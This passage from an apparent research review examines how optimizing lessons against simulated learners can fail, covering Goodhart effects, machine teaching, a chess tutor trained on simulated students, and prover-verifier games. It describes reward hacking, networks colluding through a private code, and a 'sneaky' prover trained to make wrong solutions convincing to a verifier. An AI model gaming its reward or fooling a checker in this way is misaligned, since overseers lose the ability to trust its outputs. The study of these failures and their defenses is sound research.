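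expected true gain = score × (variance of gains) / (variance of gains + variance of errors).

The two variances are equal here, so half of a high score is true gain and half is error. The top-scoring strategy has a true gain of about 2.3, while the best strategy on the list has about 3.2. Choosing by score is still far better than choosing at random, which would give an average true gain of 0. A longer list also helps, since the top score among a million strategies would be about 6.9, with a true gain of 3.4. Errors of this kind exaggerate the result and waste part of the search, but more searching never makes the choice worse.

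### Rare large errors

Now suppose that ten of the thousand strategies have errors with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

| | Ordinary errors only | Ten strategies with large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores with true gains | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Highest score | 4.6 | 15.5 |
| True gain of the top-scoring strategy | 2.3 | 0.2 |

The rank correlation hardly changes, but nearly all the benefit of choosing by score disappears, because the top strategy is almost always one of the ten. A validation study of 30 random strategies would have a 74 percent chance of missing all ten. A shorter search works better here. The top scorer among 30 random strategies has a true gain of about 1.3, which is higher than that of the top scorer among all thousand.

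Learner models can plausibly make such errors. A language model simulating a novice may already contain the knowledge that a lesson teaches, and a simulated student may have been given the feature that a strategy depends on. In both cases, the model immediately learns something that a person might never learn.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the effect of selecting for ever higher scores depends on how quickly large errors in the score become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. For example, errors above 20 might be a quarter as common as errors above 10, and errors above 40 a quarter as common again. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected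 items approaches that of items picked at random, because an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error. If large errors become rare quickly, as in a bell curve, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected items rises without limit.

A predicted test score can't exceed 100 percent, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but a similar failure is still possible. If a model correctly predicts perfect scores for one lesson and wrongly predicts them for ten others, someone choosing at random among those lessons has a one in eleven chance of picking the good one.

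Kwa and colleagues also examined two models that score chatbot answers and found score distributions consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the favorable result requires the errors to be independent of the true values, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably are not. The finding also provides little evidence about learner models, whose errors researchers can measure only by teaching people.

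### From choosing artifacts to producing them

Choosing artifacts from a fixed list limits this problem, because the only wrongly scored artifacts the search can find are those already on the list. Schut and colleagues chose chess concepts this way. AlphaZero had finished training before they built the student agent, so its strategies were not shaped to suit that student.

Training a generator on the score removes this limit, because the generator can produce artifacts that nobody would have put on a list. Kwa and colleagues cite a program that was trained on a racing video game and earned a high score without completing the course. The robot arm that swings out further and further to raise its legibility score is another example.

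Researchers can also change the learner model along with the generator, which may help or hurt. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) describes a teacher network that selects or creates examples of a concept for a student network. When the two train together, the examples teach the student network well, but people usually can't interpret them, because the networks are free to develop a private code. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes the extreme case, called collusion. If the teacher and student share a numbering of all the concepts and examples, the teacher can convey concept 7 by showing example 7, whatever that example contains.

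Training the teacher and student networks in turn, rather than jointly, led to examples that people could interpret. A good teacher of the word "dog" shows several breeds, not only dalmatians. The student stays fixed while the teacher trains, so it can't adapt to a code in the teacher's examples, and the teacher has to suit the way the student already learns.

### Computing the best lesson for an assumed learner

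Machine teaching is the extreme case of optimizing against a learner model. The teacher starts with a target belief for the learner, assumes a particular learning procedure, and computes the smallest or least effortful set of examples that produces that belief.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the task of locating a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers at or above the threshold are labeled positive and the rest negative. A learner who receives random labeled numbers needs about a thousand to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A learner who can choose which numbers to ask about needs about ten, because each answer can halve the remaining range. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

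Suppose the threshold is 0.6. The teacher could show 0.599 as negative and 0.601 as positive, or use a wider pair, 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows how three learners respond. The third learner perceives each number with a typical error of 0.05 and also has to work out whether items above or below the threshold are positive.

| Learner | Close pair | Wide pair |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the threshold midway between the examples | 0.600 | 0.600 |
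| Puts it at the lowest positive example | 0.601 | 0.700 |
| Perceives the numbers imprecisely | Learns the rule backward 49% of the time | Learns it backward 0.2% of the time |

The close pair is almost perfect for any learner with exact perception, but nearly useless for the imprecise learner, who can't tell which of the two numbers is larger. A teacher who tested lessons only on exact learners would choose the close pair and not notice this problem.

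Theories of teaching differ on this task. In the theory of the smallest teaching set, the best choice is a pair of examples close to the threshold, while curriculum learning starts with easy cases far from it. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu observed people teaching a threshold to a robot and found three strategies, one of which fits curriculum learning.

Sometimes the best lesson for the assumed learner is deliberately false. In another example from Zhu and colleagues, a learner estimates the slope of a line from one point (x, y) but shrinks the estimate toward zero:

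estimated slope = xy / (x² + λ)

The true slope is 1. A teacher who assumes λ = 1 shows the point (1, 2), which isn't on the line, and the shrinkage brings the estimate back to 1. If the learner's λ is really 2, the estimate is 2/3. That is still closer to the true slope than the 1/3 this learner would get from (1, 1), which is on the line, so an inaccurate model can be better than none. But a learner who doesn't shrink at all would get a slope of 2 from (1, 2) and exactly the right slope from (1, 1).

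*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) concludes that a good estimate of how fast the learner learns is much more important than a good estimate of what the learner knows at the start. One likely reason is that an error about initial knowledge matters less as teaching goes on, while an error about the learning rate affects every step.

Experiments with people support the general point. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues used a machine teacher to recommend examples for learning categories. People learned best when the teacher was based on a model of a limited-capacity learner, who judges each new item from a few remembered examples. It recommended idealized lessons, in which the categories were cleaner than the real ones. In *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*,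 Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues used a model of human categorization to search for rock samples for teaching the categories that geology students learn. The model correctly predicted that people trained on small, focused sets of samples would classify new rocks less well than people in another condition.

### A chess tutor trained on simulated students

The researchers behind *StudentSim*, who score simulated students on fidelity and responsiveness, also used one to train a chess tutor. The tutor is a language model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from examples of guidance. In each round of reinforcement learning, it receives a position and a real player's mistake and writes an explanation. A simulated student with fixed weights then chooses a new move, and Stockfish measures how much better that move is. The reward is

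tanh(improvement / 500),

with the improvement in hundredths of a pawn, limited to 1,500 in either direction. An improvement of two and a half pawns earns 0.46, and no improvement can earn more than 1.

Eight competitive chess players compared three tutors without knowing which was which, giving 74 sets of ratings on 30 positions. Accuracy is the share of explanations without a seriously misleading factual error. The other ratings run from 1 to 5.

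| Tutor | Accuracy | Quality of guidance | Fit to a student who prefers questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the simulated student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim with two added checks | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The result with GPT-5.4 is what one would expect if the tutor had learned to steer the student toward good moves instead of explaining the position. A reward based only on the student's next move does not penalize a false explanation that leads to a good move. Naming the move may be the easiest way to earn that reward, which would also explain the poor fit to a student who prefers questions. But the number of acceptable explanations fell only from 56 to 53, so the drop in accuracy could easily be chance. The drop was larger among the three raters with Elo ratings of 2000 or more, from 21 of 30 to 17.

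It is harder to tell why the third tutor succeeded. Its reward was multiplied by two checks that the GPT-5.4 version lacked. One lowers the reward when an explanation misdescribes the board, for example by naming a piece that isn't there. The other lowers it when the explanation doesn't teach through questions. The first check targets much of what the raters counted as inaccuracy, and the second targets the preference they had in mind when they rated fit. With these checks, the tutor might have improved as much if its student had been GPT-5.4 or any other model that follows advice.

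The researchers argue that the simulator deserves credit for both parts because the checks use its internal numbers, which a closed model such as GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. But the checks score only the tutor's text, so they could also have multiplied the reward from GPT-5.4's moves. Adding that version, and one with StudentSim but no checks, would separate the effect of the simulator from that of the checks.

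Training lasted only 20 steps, with a small penalty for departing from the original tutor, so the experiment also can't show what longer optimization against StudentSim would do. The raters judged explanations, but no players studied with the tutors. The researchers leave measuring how real students learn to a later study.

### Small checkers in place of hurried people

Prover–verifier games retrain the stand-in as the generator improves. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers first rewarded language models only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. The solutions grew long and eventually largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

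The remedy used a small language model, the verifier, in place of the hurried person. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from all the earlier rounds.
2. A larger model, the prover, trains in two roles. The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.

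The sneaky solutions reveal the verifier's errors, and the verifier trains on these solutions in the next round. As the rounds progressed, the prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

The main human test collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, and more of them were correct. A prover trained only for correctness solved about 80 percent of the problems, compared with about 60 percent for the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They use "legibility" to mean ease of checking, whereas in robotics it means revealing a goal.

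Verifiers worked when they had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. One with a ten-thousandth was too weak, and the prover's solutions degenerated. One as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, possibly because a prover so similar to it can easily predict its mistakes. A learner model that closely resembles the generator may therefore be a poor choice, even if it is very capable.

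In a variant without roles, the prover maximized the verifier's score, and the verifier trained on the results. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. This was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have hidden a difference.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the tax by separating solving from explaining. One model learns to solve problems and is then held fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right and the translator 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a prover trained in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee note that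 their version of the ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its low score. They did not test the solutions on people.

The same division would suit machine discoveries, with a chess engine finding strategies and another system turning them into lessons. But checking a solution is different from learning from it, and Kirchner and colleagues limited each person to four hours of work to prevent learning effects. Their game also relies on problems with known answers, which make it easy to correct the verifier every round. A learner model would have to be corrected against measured human learning gains, so each correction requires teaching people.

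### Defenses

Using several models helps if their errors differ. In the example with ordinary errors, averaging four models with independent errors raises the true gain of the chosen strategy from 2.3 to 2.9. If the models share half of their error variance, the gain rises only to 2.5. Language models are likely to share errors, since their difficulty ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the human data. Adding a rule-learning program such as the Apprentice Learner would probably help more than adding another language model.

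Averaging is less useful against rare large errors, since an error of 20 in one of four models still adds 5 to the average. Taking the lowest score is safer, because it is far too high only when every model makes a large error. If two models each do so on 1 percent of strategies, independently, both do so on only one in 10,000. However, a good strategy can then be rejected because one model scores it too low. Zhu and colleagues describe the same choice in machine teaching, where the teacher can compute a lesson for the average of several possible learners or for the worst case. In the threshold task, the wide pair of examples is better for the worst case. Zhu and colleagues also suggest asking the learner a few questions during the lesson and revising the assumed model to fit the answers.

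Limiting the search prevents some of the damage, but someone has to know where to stop. *SimHack* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts, before training, when detectable reward hacking will begin. Reward hacking is behavior that raises the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The simulator learns from a few earlier training runs how the probabilities of correct, hacking and other responses change for each prompt. For lessons, hacking would mean improving the simulated learner's results without improving those of human learners, and identifying such cases in the earlier runs would require tests with people.

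A penalty for unfamiliar artifacts keeps the search near material on which the model has been checked. The usual penalty is the KL measure that Schut and colleagues used to train their student agent, here comparing the generator's outputs before and after training. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that once in a million attempts, the original generator produces a useless artifact that the model scores 10,000 too high. Training the generator to produce it once in a thousand attempts raises the average score by 10, with a KL penalty of only about 0.006. Shifting a bell curve of scores with a standard deviation of 1 up by 10 would give a penalty of 50. The penalty can therefore be much smaller for producing more useless artifacts than for a real improvement that raises the average score by the same amount. Limiting the score,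 as the chess tutor's reward does, prevents this failure, but the score then can't distinguish between artifacts that reach the limit.

Penalizing unfamiliarity has another drawback, because machine discoveries are valuable partly for being unfamiliar. A strict penalty would reject the long-term pawn sacrifice along with the nonsense. It makes more sense to penalize unfamiliar presentation but not unfamiliar strategy. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest teaching with real images or documents, since artificial ones may look nonsensical to people.

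Of these defenses, only regular tests on people measure the intended quantity, and they don't have to cover the whole list. In the example with ten large errors, suppose people test the 50 highest-scoring strategies, and the measured gains have a typical error of 0.7. About four of the 50 are there because of large errors in the model's scores, but people learn little from them, so they rarely get the best human result. The strategy with the best human result has a true gain of about 2.7, compared with 0.2 for the one with the highest model score.

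When a generator trains on the score, these tests have to continue throughout training, with artifacts from its latest version. If the score keeps rising while the human gain levels off or falls, further training is exploiting the learner model's errors. Researchers may also want to use the human results to correct the learner model, but those results can't then serve as an independent check. Some tests, with different people and different artifacts, must therefore stay out of both training and decisions about which version of the generator to keep.
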